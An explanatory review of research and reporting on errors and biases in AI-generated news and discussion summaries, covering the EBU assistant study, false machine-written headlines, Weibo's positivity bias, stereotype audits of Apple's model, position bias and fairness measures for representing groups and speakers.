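Many of the factual errors came from old information. In late May 2025 three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The assistants did especially badly on fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

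Other errors were more like those a summarizer makes. In an answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. All the numbers in the answer appear in the source, but a reader would conclude that climate change played a part in about one event in nine.

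Quotations were unreliable too. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12 percent had a significant problem with them. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity got three quotations wrong. The BBC could not find two of them anywhere, and the third changed a union leader's words from "savage pay cuts" in the article to "drastic pay reductions".

### How to read the 45 percent

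The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), added "45% of the time" to that title. This goes further than the study does, because an answer could be correct in every detail and still count toward the 45 percent if it had no links. Missing links are a fault, since readers can't check the answer, but they don't misrepresent the news.

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls to about 34 percent. Gemini had by far the highest overall rate of significant issues, but the lowest rate of significant factual errors of the four assistants. Its weakness was sourcing. In 54 percent of its answers, it credited information to a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to check, while no other assistant did so in more than 4 percent. Typically, Gemini used a phrase such as "according to" a broadcaster without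 linking to that broadcaster's work.

Every question asked for a particular broadcaster's reporting, and the EBU suspects that this led Gemini to mention the broadcaster instead of using its articles. Most people don't phrase their questions that way, so Gemini's 76 percent may be higher than it would be in ordinary use. Other choices probably made the test easier than real life. The assistants could read articles that publishers usually block, and because the broadcasters had to agree on the questions well in advance, few concerned breaking stories.

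A more serious limit for judging summaries is that nobody gave the assistants a text to summarize. They had to find and choose sources before writing, so a wrong answer could come from a bad search, an outdated article or a misreading of a good one. The closest result to a test of faithfulness is that 15 percent of answers referring to the broadcaster's own content contained significant inaccuracies attributed to that content. That figure includes answers that named a broadcaster without pointing to any article, so it does not cleanly measure how well the assistants condensed what they read.

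The graders also worked for organizations with a stake in the result. Public broadcasters lose visitors to AI assistants, and the EBU used the findings to press for regulation. Hiding the assistants' names protected against favoritism between companies, but not against a tendency to grade all of them strictly. Journalists are more likely than other readers to object when an assistant describes their employer as a critic of the Hungarian prime minister, as Gemini did with Sweden's SVT. But checking facts against sources is part of their job, and the EBU published many of the answers with the errors marked, so readers can judge how serious those errors are.

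Some broadcasters seem to have graded more strictly than others. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. Some of that gap may reflect small samples, since each broadcaster had only about 120 answers to the shared questions, or weaker performance by the assistants in some languages. But the EBU accepts that differences in grading probably contributed. The overall figure is better treated as evidence that serious problems were common in mid-2025 than as a precise rate.

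### Improvement, and the missing repeat

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study. The EBU compared the BBC's 362 answers from the first round with its 237 from the second. The share with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12 to 3 percent. Significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 percent, which could be due to chance. Gemini's accuracy improved greatly, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not improve.

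The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which makes the improvement more impressive. The improvement is less impressive than that suggests, though, because the second round's questions were less likely to be about breaking news.

These results are now old. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI had replaced that model in the free version before the study came out. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, however, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in its account of the EBU's case, which suggests that no full repeat had appeared by then. The same article cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10 percent of respondents used chatbots for news, up from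 7 percent for AI assistants in the institute's 2025 survey.

Newer tests use different questions, and chatbots have done better on them than search summaries. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

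Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, a fault the EBU had also found, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. The test did not produce a figure comparable to the EBU's 45 percent.

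### Rewritten headlines and trending jokes

Google has repeated some of Apple's mistakes in Discover, the article feed in its phone app. The Verge reported in December 2025 that Google was showing some users machine-written headlines of a few words in place of the publishers' own. An Ars Technica article about the likely cost of a new game console, the Steam Machine, was headlined "Steam Machine price revealed", although the manufacturer had not announced a price. A piece about a trick involving child characters in the video game *Baldur's Gate 3* became "BG3 players exploit children". Google called the headlines a small experiment, but a month later it told The Verge that they were now a feature.

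The new headlines fail in much the same way as stacked alerts, because they are too short to include the qualification that made the original true. Discover shows them beside the publisher's name, so readers are likely to blame the publisher for misleading clickbait its editors never wrote.

Grok's summaries of trending stories on X contained errors for a different reason: the model worked from users' posts and sometimes took jokes literally. In April 2024, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed every shot in a game in Sacramento, and fans joked that he was "shooting bricks", slang for missing badly. Ars Technica reported that X then displayed the headline "Klay Thompson Accused in Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree". Earlier that month, according to Mashable, X had promoted a Grok headline about an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv that had not happened. X included a small notice that Grok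 could make mistakes.

Unlike a newspaper article, a trending topic hasn't been through an editor, and it may consist largely of rumor and sarcasm. A summary can reproduce the posts fairly well and still report something false. Using professional sources doesn't entirely remove this problem. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it presented material from a satirical segment on the broadcaster's own programs as reporting.

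### What a false headline can prove

A single confirmed false alert proves that a product can fail in that way. If the original text is available, it may also show how, as with the lost arrest warrant. It doesn't show how often the product fails, because nobody outside the company knows how many summaries it produced. Apple has not published the number of errors users reported. Outsiders also usually can't reproduce one of its summaries, because each appears on a private screen and depends on which alerts had stacked up on that phone.

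The cases that become public are not typical either. People share screenshots of mistakes that are shocking or funny and involve somebody famous. They don't share correct summaries, and may never notice a wrong date in a story about a local council.

If one news summary in a thousand were false and five million people each received four a day, the feature would produce 20,000 false summaries daily, enough for journalists to keep finding examples. Yet a typical user would receive a false summary only about once every eight months, and could honestly report that the feature works well.

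The favorable reports about iOS 26 have the same weakness. A user who received four news summaries a day would have seen about 120 in the first month. Even if none of them was wrong, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.5 percent. This estimate assumes the user would have recognized an error, which often requires opening the article.

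## How do summarizers choose what to keep?

A summarizer of online discussion chooses what to keep both when it samples posts and when it writes the summary. Summaries of Weibo discussions were much more positive than the posts they represented, and most of the difference arose during writing. In an audit of Apple's model, summaries mentioned a person's ethnicity less often when the person was White. Some models also give extra weight to whatever comes first in the input, though several recent tests found little or no sign of this.

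### Tone at each stage on Weibo

In *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, Liu and Zhang measured the two stages separately. For each hashtag in their November 2024 data, a language model trained to rate sentiment scored the summary, the sampled posts and all the posts from a seven-day period. Scores usually fell between −2 (very negative) and 2 (very positive), and Liu and Zhang averaged them within each hashtag and then across hashtags.

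| Texts | Number | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 644,485 | 0.39 |
| Sampled posts | 22,172 | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 2,421 | 1.04 |

Sampling raised the average by 0.06 and writing raised it by 0.59, about ten times as much. A perfectly representative sample would therefore have done little to fix these summaries.

Some of the larger gap may come from how sentiment was measured. Summaries are polished, while posts are full of slang, emoji and half-sentences, and a sentiment model may score the two differently even when they express the same opinions. Scoring neutral summaries of the same posts written by people would show how much of the 0.59 comes from the change of style, but the study did not do this.

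### How much could chance explain?

Liu and Zhang's main evidence for bias in sampling is that 1,939 of the 2,421 hashtags, or 80 percent, showed a statistically significant difference between the scores of all their posts and the typical score of their sampled posts. By chance, such tests should find a significant difference for only 5 percent of hashtags.

But the 5 percent benchmark is wrong here, because the test treats the typical score of the sampled posts as exact, although it comes from only about nine posts. If Weibo had picked nine posts at random from a hashtag's 266, their average would usually miss the average of all 266 by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The test allows only for uncertainty in the 266, so it reports a significant difference at about an eighth of a standard deviation. A random sample would exceed that limit roughly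 70 percent of the time.

So an unbiased system could have produced most of those 1,939 results. The 70 percent is approximate because it assumes that every hashtag had the average number of posts and that the posts' scores followed a bell curve. The study's second check compares the whole spread of scores in the two sets. It has a similar weakness, because nine scores can't reproduce the spread of 266, however fairly the system picks them.

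The averages are better evidence because random errors in individual samples mostly cancel out over 2,421 hashtags. Even if users were as divided as the scale from −2 to 2 allows, chance would typically move the overall average by only about 0.014. The observed difference was 0.06, so Weibo's sampling probably favored positive posts, but only slightly.

The evidence for the writing stage is much stronger. For that stage, Liu and Zhang also tested the average gap between each summary and its sampled posts. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.62, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

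### Why were the summaries so positive?

Liu and Zhang noticed that the sampled posts tended to come from influential users, such as accounts with many followers or verified institutions. An institution announcing a new railway line is likely to sound more positive than a passenger delayed on the old one. This is a plausible reason for the small shift in sampling, but they did not measure how much these accounts contributed to it. It also can't directly explain why the summaries were more positive than the sampled posts.

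Their other explanation is political. China's government has long regulated online discussion and promoted what it calls "positive energy". Weibo or its developers might have trained or instructed the model accordingly, which could affect both stages. Deleting critical posts would not produce the same pattern, because posts deleted before the researchers collected their data would be missing from both the full discussion and the sample. But the study covers one platform in one country, so it can't separate the effect of Chinese regulation from tendencies common to language models everywhere.

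Some evidence suggests that summarizing models can favor the positive parts of a story. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), openly available models summarized interviews in which Americans told their life stories. One woman had found the training for her first job so overwhelming that she did not take the job. A summary written by a person included this, but one by a small Llama model left it out and said she "excelled" as a secretary. The themes the model listed for her life included gratitude, resilience and contentment, but no hardships.

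Models also distorted some of those interviews by making them sound more negative. A Black interviewee described growing up with few positive interactions with white people, and a model summarized this as "hatred for white people". Another summary reduced a man's life to addiction and left out his early success at school. Models may tend to simplify a mixed story into a single tone, whether good or bad.

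The same tendency could have raised Weibo's averages even if the system had no preference for good news. In the part of the study that looked at later posts, 1,567 hashtags had positive summaries and 642 had negative ones. If the system turned mild approval into enthusiasm and mild annoyance into anger, the overall average would rise because approval was more common. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether summaries of mostly negative discussions were more or less negative than the posts themselves, which the published averages don't show.

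### Did the summaries affect later posts?

A positive summary might encourage people to write more positive posts, but this is hard to show. Comparing posts before and after a summary appears is not enough, because discussions change tone on their own as the first shock fades, and hashtags with summaries may cover different subjects from those without, so comparing them doesn't settle the question either.

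The method called difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It takes the change over time in the group with summaries and subtracts the change in the group without:

effect = (after − before, with summaries) − (after − before, without summaries)

Suppose average sentiment rises from 0.40 to 0.55 under hashtags with summaries, and from 0.30 to 0.40 under the others. The estimated effect is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had received summaries. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether sentiment in the two groups changed by similar amounts before the summaries were introduced.

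In late 2024, only some trending hashtags had summaries. Liu and Zhang had not chosen which ones, so they could treat the difference as a natural experiment. They compared 2,209 hashtags with summaries to 2,728 without, splitting each hashtag's posts into those before and after it last appeared on the trending list. The two groups had not differed significantly in the days before that point.

They found no effect. Positive summaries were associated with a change of −0.041 and negative summaries with a change of +0.013, neither distinguishable from zero. The result held when they matched hashtags by type, popularity, length and time on the trending list, and when they excluded hashtags that had trended more than once.

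The 95 percent confidence interval for positive summaries runs from about −0.12 to 0.04, so a large rise in the average sentiment of later posts is unlikely. But that average includes everyone who posted, and perhaps few of them opened the folded summary. If one poster in twenty read it and became half a point more positive, the average would rise by only 0.025, too little for the study to detect.

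The study may also have missed an effect because it counted all posts from the day a hashtag trended as "before". Summaries typically appeared that same day, so the "before" posts included any that people wrote after reading the summary. Weibo switched the feature on for a hashtag only after enough users had requested it, so the two groups may have differed in ways that matching could not remove. The null result is useful evidence about an inconspicuous feature in its first months, but much weaker evidence about summaries at the top of a thread, or about Weibo since May 2025, by which time summaries had their own tab on its website.

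### Counting whose posts get in

An older way to compare a summary with its source, besides measuring sentiment, is to count whose posts the summary includes. This is easy when a summarizer copies posts whole. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) started this line of research with eight extractive algorithms. Each algorithm chose 50 tweets from each of three collections, which covered the 2016 US election, the #MeToo movement and the allergy drug Claritin.

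They judged the results by three standards. Equal representation gives every group the same number of tweets, while proportional representation gives each group its share of the source. The third standard comes from American rules on hiring and is more lenient than proportional representation. Under this standard, a group is under-represented if the algorithm selects its tweets at less than 80 percent of the rate for the most favored group.

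Many summaries failed the 80 percent rule. Among the #MeToo tweets, two algorithms selected too many by women and five selected too many by men. This also affected content, because most of the women's tweets supported the movement, while many of the men's warned about its side effects. The choice of algorithm, which no reader would see, could change which view dominated the summary.

Chance also affects these results. Women wrote 62 percent of the Claritin tweets. The LexRank algorithm chose 34 tweets by women and 16 by men and failed the 80 percent rule, while ClusterRank chose 33 and 17 and passed. Four of the eight algorithms failed, but a random draw of 50 tweets from this collection would also fail nearly half the time. The Claritin results therefore don't show that the algorithms preferred one sex, though the summaries still under-represented some users, which matters whatever the cause.

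To avoid such accidents, a designer has to set each group's share of the summary deliberately. Dash and colleagues built algorithms that do this, and the summaries were about as good as those from the best existing methods. They did not recommend a single standard, since the right one depends on the use. For example, equal shares would give the election's neutral tweets, 7 percent of the total, as much room as the pro-Republican ones, which made up 62 percent.

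### What Apple's model keeps about people

An abstractive summarizer can also treat people differently through single words. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026) tested this on Apple's model for iPhones and other devices. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the auditors wrote 200 news stories and made four versions of each, changing only the main character's stated ethnicity. The model summarized each version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries.

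The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53 percent of the time for White characters, 64 percent for Black characters, 86 percent for Hispanic characters and 89 percent for Asian characters. The ten summaries of each version are probably very similar, so each group provides closer to 200 independent cases than 2,000. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the differences, particularly those between White characters and Hispanic or Asian characters.

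Because the versions were otherwise identical, the difference in rates clearly shows salience bias, but it doesn't show which rate is right. Depending on whether ethnicity matters to the story, the model may drop it too often for White people or keep it too often for everyone, most of all for Asian people. Either way, someone who read only summaries of crime reports could be misled, because the summaries would mention ethnicity more often for Hispanic suspects than for White ones, even if every original report had stated it.

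The audit also tested whether the model would invent connections. It used more than 70,000 short texts that mentioned two people with different jobs and then used a pronoun that could refer to either. A text of this type might read, "The surgeon spoke to the nurse because she was late." A faithful summary has to leave open who was late. Apple's model linked the pronoun to one of the two people in 77 percent of cases, and 67 percent of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as linking "she" to the nurse. Choices unrelated to gender would have followed the stereotype about half the time.

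In another 900 ambiguous texts, on subjects such as religion, disability and nationality, the model invented a connection 15 percent of the time, and 72 percent of those connections matched a stereotype. One text mentioned two panelists and said one did not know the topic. The summary said it was the panelist of short stature.

Using a small model doesn't make these errors unavoidable. Google's Gemma3-1B, with about a third as many parameters, invented a connection in 6 percent of the same 900 texts, and 59 percent of those connections matched a stereotype. If each text was summarized once, the 59 percent comes from roughly 54 cases, too few to distinguish it from an even split. Gemma is not necessarily the better summarizer overall, since a summary that omits one of the two people can't link anything to that person.

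The main objection to the audit is that its texts were artificial. AppleInsider considers this the audit's biggest flaw, because real messages may not contain pronouns as ambiguous as those in the test. AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are "not naturalistic notifications". This is a strong reason not to read the 77 percent as an everyday error rate, since real senders usually make clear whom they mean, and we don't know how often they fail to. The objection is weaker against the ethnicity result, because real news stories do sometimes state a person's ethnicity.

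The auditors also tested the model through Apple's developer tools, not through notifications on ordinary phones. The finished feature may give the model different instructions, so their results are closer to a laboratory test than to an audit of that feature. Apple has since introduced a third generation of its models.

### Does it help to come first?

Position bias is the tendency to give text more or less weight because of its place in the input. In news it is often harmless, because reporters put the main facts at the top. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) point out in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* that copying an article's first few sentences can produce a better-scoring summary than many trained models do. Online discussions don't follow this convention, and a comment may come first only because its writer was online at the time. *ThreadSumm*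 (2026) warns that a summarizer favoring early posts will over-represent whichever group or view comes first.

If a platform feeds comments to the model in order of popularity, position bias would favor popular comments, which sampling may already have favored. Chronological order would instead favor the earliest comments.

Olabisi and Agrawal tested the effect with 25 sets of 90 tweets, 30 in each of three dialects of English. When they grouped the tweets by dialect, most models produced summaries closest in meaning to the group that came first. The gap between the best and worst represented dialects averaged 0.09 to 0.14 on a similarity scale, depending on which dialect came first, and 0.04 when the tweets were mixed. The effect was strongest in older models such as BART. For Claude 3 Opus, the most recent of the seven models, the gap was about 0.05 in every order.

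Tests of newer models have produced conflicting results. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The model summarized each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent every side fairly. Summaries scored as closer in meaning to an article when it came first, whatever its position on abortion. But order explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in those scores and had no significant effect on shared wording or on a measure of factual consistency. The first article may have influenced the summary's vocabulary more than its content.

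In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on groups of political news articles. Using five measures of fairness, they found no significant effect of input order, but the summaries consistently under-represented centrist views and over-represented partisan ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) also found no consistent order effect for GPT-5-mini or a Qwen model in summaries of 500 to 1,000 public comments.

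Input length may partly explain why the studies disagree. Huang and colleagues used fewer than 5,000 words per event, while position bias is best known from long inputs. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found a U-shaped pattern, in which models summarized the beginning and end of long documents faithfully but neglected the middle. The models in that study are now old, and the later result on public comments suggests that newer ones handle long lists better.

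Shuffling the comments before summarizing them is a simple precaution that prevents the same group from benefiting every time, although somebody's comment still comes first in any single summary. Another approach is to summarize the beginning, middle and end separately and then join the results. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) singles out this method in its work on primacy, the over-weighting of early text.

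### What do models treat as important?

Position and stereotypes explain only some of a model's choices. To study the rest, *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) assumed that a model should drop the least important material first as its summary gets shorter. The researchers had 13 models summarize medical abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They then checked which questions, such as what condition a trial treated, a reader could still answer at each length.

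The models kept much the same points when asked to summarize the same text several times, and models from different companies agreed with each other about as much as models from the same company. They also kept some less common kinds of information. Biological markers came up in only 40 percent of the medical abstracts, but they appeared regularly in summaries of the abstracts that mentioned them.

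The models' priorities matched human ones poorly. Eighteen experts rated how important each question was, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.24 with what the models kept, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Summaries made by selecting text at random scored 0.22. In medical abstracts, physicians rated statistical results 5 out of 5, but GPT-4o and other models mostly included them only in longer summaries. In astrophysics, the models gave high priority to a study's broader context, which several experts considered unnecessary because readers in the field would know it.

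The experts also disagreed among themselves, especially about astrophysics, where the correlation between their ratings was only 0.16. They rated questions in general instead of writing summaries, so they might have made different choices when summarizing a real text. The texts were mostly technical, and nobody knows whether the same gap exists for comment threads.

A model's ratings of what is important are a poor guide to what its summaries keep. When the researchers had models rate the importance of the same questions, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the models' own summaries. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did better, but still reached only 0.50 and 0.56. A platform therefore can't rely on these ratings to find out what a model will leave out, and has to check the summaries themselves.

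Ordinary readers may be easier to match than experts. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) compares models' choices with passages that people highlighted on web pages they had chosen to read. Such a comparison has to correct for position and length, because both strongly affect what people pay attention to. Otherwise, a program that always picked long sentences near the top could appear to match readers' choices even though it ignored the page's meaning.

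## Whose opinions disappear from a summary?

Suppose 100 people comment on the plan to close the main street. Sixty are in favor, 30 are against, and 10 would rather close it only on weekends. The summary has room for three sentences, each of which can present one group's view. The table shows how many sentences each group would get under two of the standards that Dash and colleagues used for tweets, proportional and equal treatment of groups.

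| View | Comments | Proportional treatment | In whole sentences | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favor | 60 | 1.8 sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Against | 30 | 0.9 sentences | 1 | 1 |
| Weekends only | 10 | 0.3 sentences | 0 | 1 |

If space is divided proportionally, the weekend group's share rounds to zero and its idea disappears, even though it might be the one compromise both sides could accept. Giving each view equal space keeps the idea, but it also gives each weekend commenter six times as much space as each supporter, and a reader who sees three views side by side could easily conclude that the town is split three ways.

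A longer summary would solve the rounding problem but not the conflict between the two rules. With 30 sentences, proportional treatment gives the groups 18, 9 and 3, while equal treatment gives them 10 each. Because proportional treatment aims to be fair to people and equal treatment to views, the results match only when all the groups are the same size. Equal treatment also depends on who defines the groups. If the summarizer split supporters into those who want a safe walk to school and those who want café tables, the two groups would together get half the summary instead of a third.

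Stating the numbers would avoid much of this: "Sixty of 100 commenters support the plan, 30 oppose it and 10 prefer a weekend closure." That still leaves two sentences for people's reasons. But the system has to read all 100 comments and count them correctly, and one that samples as few posts as Weibo's did may miss the smallest group. Displayed percentages can also sway readers.

### Measuring coverage instead of room

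Counting sentences works badly when people repeat one another. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a product with two-thirds positive reviews and one-third negative. The positive reviews mostly make the same two points, while the negative ones raise four different points. A summary that kept these proportions would have to repeat a positive point. They propose counting how many source texts each summary sentence covers, since one sentence can cover forty people who all said the same thing.

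Their measure, Equal Coverage, is the average gap between one group's chance of being covered and everybody's:

EC = (1/K) × Σ<sub>k</sub> |p − p<sub>k</sub>|

Here K is the number of groups, p<sub>k</sub> is the chance that a random text from group k supports a random sentence of the summary, and p is the same chance for a random text from the whole source. A perfectly fair summary scores 0. To estimate these chances, GPT-3.5 splits the summary into simple statements, and a smaller model estimates how likely each statement is to follow from each text.

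In the street example, suppose every comment supports only the sentences about its own group. For the summary with two sentences in favor and one against, p<sub>k</sub> is 2/3 for supporters, 1/3 for opponents and 0 for the weekend group. For all 100 comments together, p is 0.5. The gaps are 0.17, 0.17 and 0.5, so the score is 0.28. With one sentence per group, every p<sub>k</sub> is 1/3 and the score is 0, so equal treatment gets the better score in this simple case.

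To test whether people agree with Equal Coverage, Li and colleagues chose 25 summaries of product reviews on which it and a proportional measure disagreed. Annotators agreed with Equal Coverage on 17 and with the proportional measure on 8. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but 25 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about one time in nine, so the result is only modest support for Equal Coverage.

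Equal Coverage also doesn't measure how much a summary covers, because it only compares coverage between groups. The summary "People commented on the plan" would get a perfect score because it follows from all 100 comments, but so would a summary that matched none of them. This probably explains why, on all five collections of texts in the study, sentences picked at random from the sources scored as well as or better than all 13 models tested. A random sentence from one tweet rarely follows from any other tweet, so every group's coverage is close to zero and the gaps between groups are small.

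A companion measure, Coverage Parity, averages over many summaries to detect whether the same group is repeatedly under-represented. Most of the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, gave negative product reviews too much coverage and positive ones too little. Nearly all the models also tended to over-represent whichever sentiment was in the majority among the reviews. With political tweets, all of them favored the left, but with news articles most favored the right, so the results don't point to a single political leaning.

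### Asking people whether a summary represents them

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, researchers collected 3,000 opinions from a representative sample of Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries from varying numbers of these opinions.

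Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, read a summary, and rated four qualities from 1 to 5:

- **Representativeness:** how well the summary reflects the rater's own view.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it contains.
- **Neutrality:** whether it is balanced.
- **Policy approval:** whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it.

Each person also compared the summary with a second one. The opinions and ratings together form a dataset called DeliberationBank.

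The researchers used most of the ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four scores that person would give the summary. On ratings held back from training, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with the real scores. The best general-purpose LLM judge averaged about 0.20, and no general-purpose judge exceeded 0.4 on any single quality.

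The researchers attribute the general judges' weak results to known biases and instability. The task itself is probably another reason, because a judge can check whether an opinion appears in a summary, but the raters reported whether they felt represented, and two people with the same opinion can differ about that. DeliberationJudge was also trained on 3,600 examples of such ratings, while the general judges had only the written guidelines.

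DeliberationJudge is still imprecise. A correlation of 0.48 means it accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Its ranking of the five models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, and a random ordering would do at least that well about one time in six.

The researchers used this judge to score summaries by 18 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages ranged only from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off.

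To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Because the researchers rescaled the ratings, 0.08 equals roughly six-tenths of a point on the five-point scale, so the summaries represented these people less well but usually didn't leave them out entirely.

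People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten questions. They found an average gap of 0.036, compared with 0.001 for groups chosen at random. But the software looked for opinions far from the rest in meaning, and a summary is almost certain to resemble typical opinions more than unusual ones. The self-reported result is better evidence, although it covers only two questions.

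According to the study's abstract, the order of the opinions also affects the summary, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study for that claim. But the study's own order test, mentioned earlier, found no consistent effect. The evidence that summaries underrepresent minorities is much stronger than the evidence that order matters in lists like these.

### Which speakers lose out in a debate

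The order of speeches matters more in a parliamentary debate. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. Such summaries have to name people, so they measured how well the summaries represented each speaker.

For each speaker, another model read only the summary and reconstructed the person's issues, positions, arguments and proposals. The researchers then compared the reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning. If the summary left a speaker out, there was nothing to reconstruct and the speaker scored about zero. Three experts checked 30 of the reconstructions against the summaries, and 96 percent of their judgments were favorable.

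A small invented debate shows why this is necessary. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries. When the researchers scored whole summaries in the usual way, one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions got 0.72, higher than the 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase. Scoring speaker by speaker put the paraphrase ahead, 0.56 to 0.50. That margin is narrow, so the method is better suited to finding patterns across hundreds of speeches than to judging a single summary.

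How well a summary represented speakers depended most clearly on the order in which they spoke. Anthropic's two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small open models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favored late speakers and left out many of those in the middle. GPT-5 showed little bias by speaking order.

Speakers of languages other than English also scored lower, especially when their language had little text online. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The researchers suggest that those translations may have lost some detail. The scoring may also have contributed, because it compared English reconstructions with speeches in the original language, and software for such comparisons works less well in less common languages.

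Summaries by the Claude models represented left-of-center parties more fully than others. The difference was mostly in how much of the parties' speeches the summaries included, rather than how accurately they reported it. The comparison adjusted for speaking order but not for the length or content of the speeches, so it doesn't establish that political leaning itself caused the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues tried two remedies for the speaking-order bias. Instructing the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect, but dividing the task into steps worked. A model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, such as position and proposal. It then combined all the positions into one summary, all the proposals into another, and so on, before merging these into a summary of the debate.

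This procedure reduced the speaking-order bias in all five models, partly by lowering the scores of speakers the bias had favored. For Claude Sonnet 4, the expected score in the study's statistical model rose from about 0.17 to 0.26 for a speaker halfway through a debate and fell from 0.46 to 0.38 for the opening speaker. The gaps between languages and parties remained. In Phi-4's summaries, the advantage of left-of-center parties became measurable only with the new procedure, because the ordinary summaries had left out too many speakers from every party.

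### Does summarizing manufacture consensus?

Governments also use language models to process public consultations, where a lost opinion can affect a decision. *When Models Disagree* (2026) warns that the usual accuracy tests can't show whether such a summary represents what the public submitted. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, argues that summaries can produce a "manufactured consensus", in which dissent disappears and the public seems to agree.

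Mahajan proposes a set of measures and applies them to Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy. The audit compares about 2,500 responses on education and 2,750 on trust with the government's six-sentence summary of each topic. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A person's coverage is the similarity between their response and the closest summary sentence:

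c(i) = max<sub>j</sub> cos(e<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>j</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>j</sub> are the embeddings of person i's response and summary sentence j, and cos is a similarity score that equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Some of the other measures build on this one.

| Measure | What it captures | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | Similarity of responses to the summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
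| Same, random baseline | Similarity to six randomly chosen responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Exclusion | People whose coverage is more than one standard deviation below average | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Wasserstein distance | Least effort needed to move the responses' embeddings onto the summary's | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| Gini coefficient | Inequality of coverage, where 0 is perfect equality | 0.183 | 0.148 |
| Forward recall | Share of participants' key phrases that reach the summary | 13.2% | 18.2% |
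| Backward precision | Share of the summary's key phrases that come from participants | 76.7% | 83.3% |

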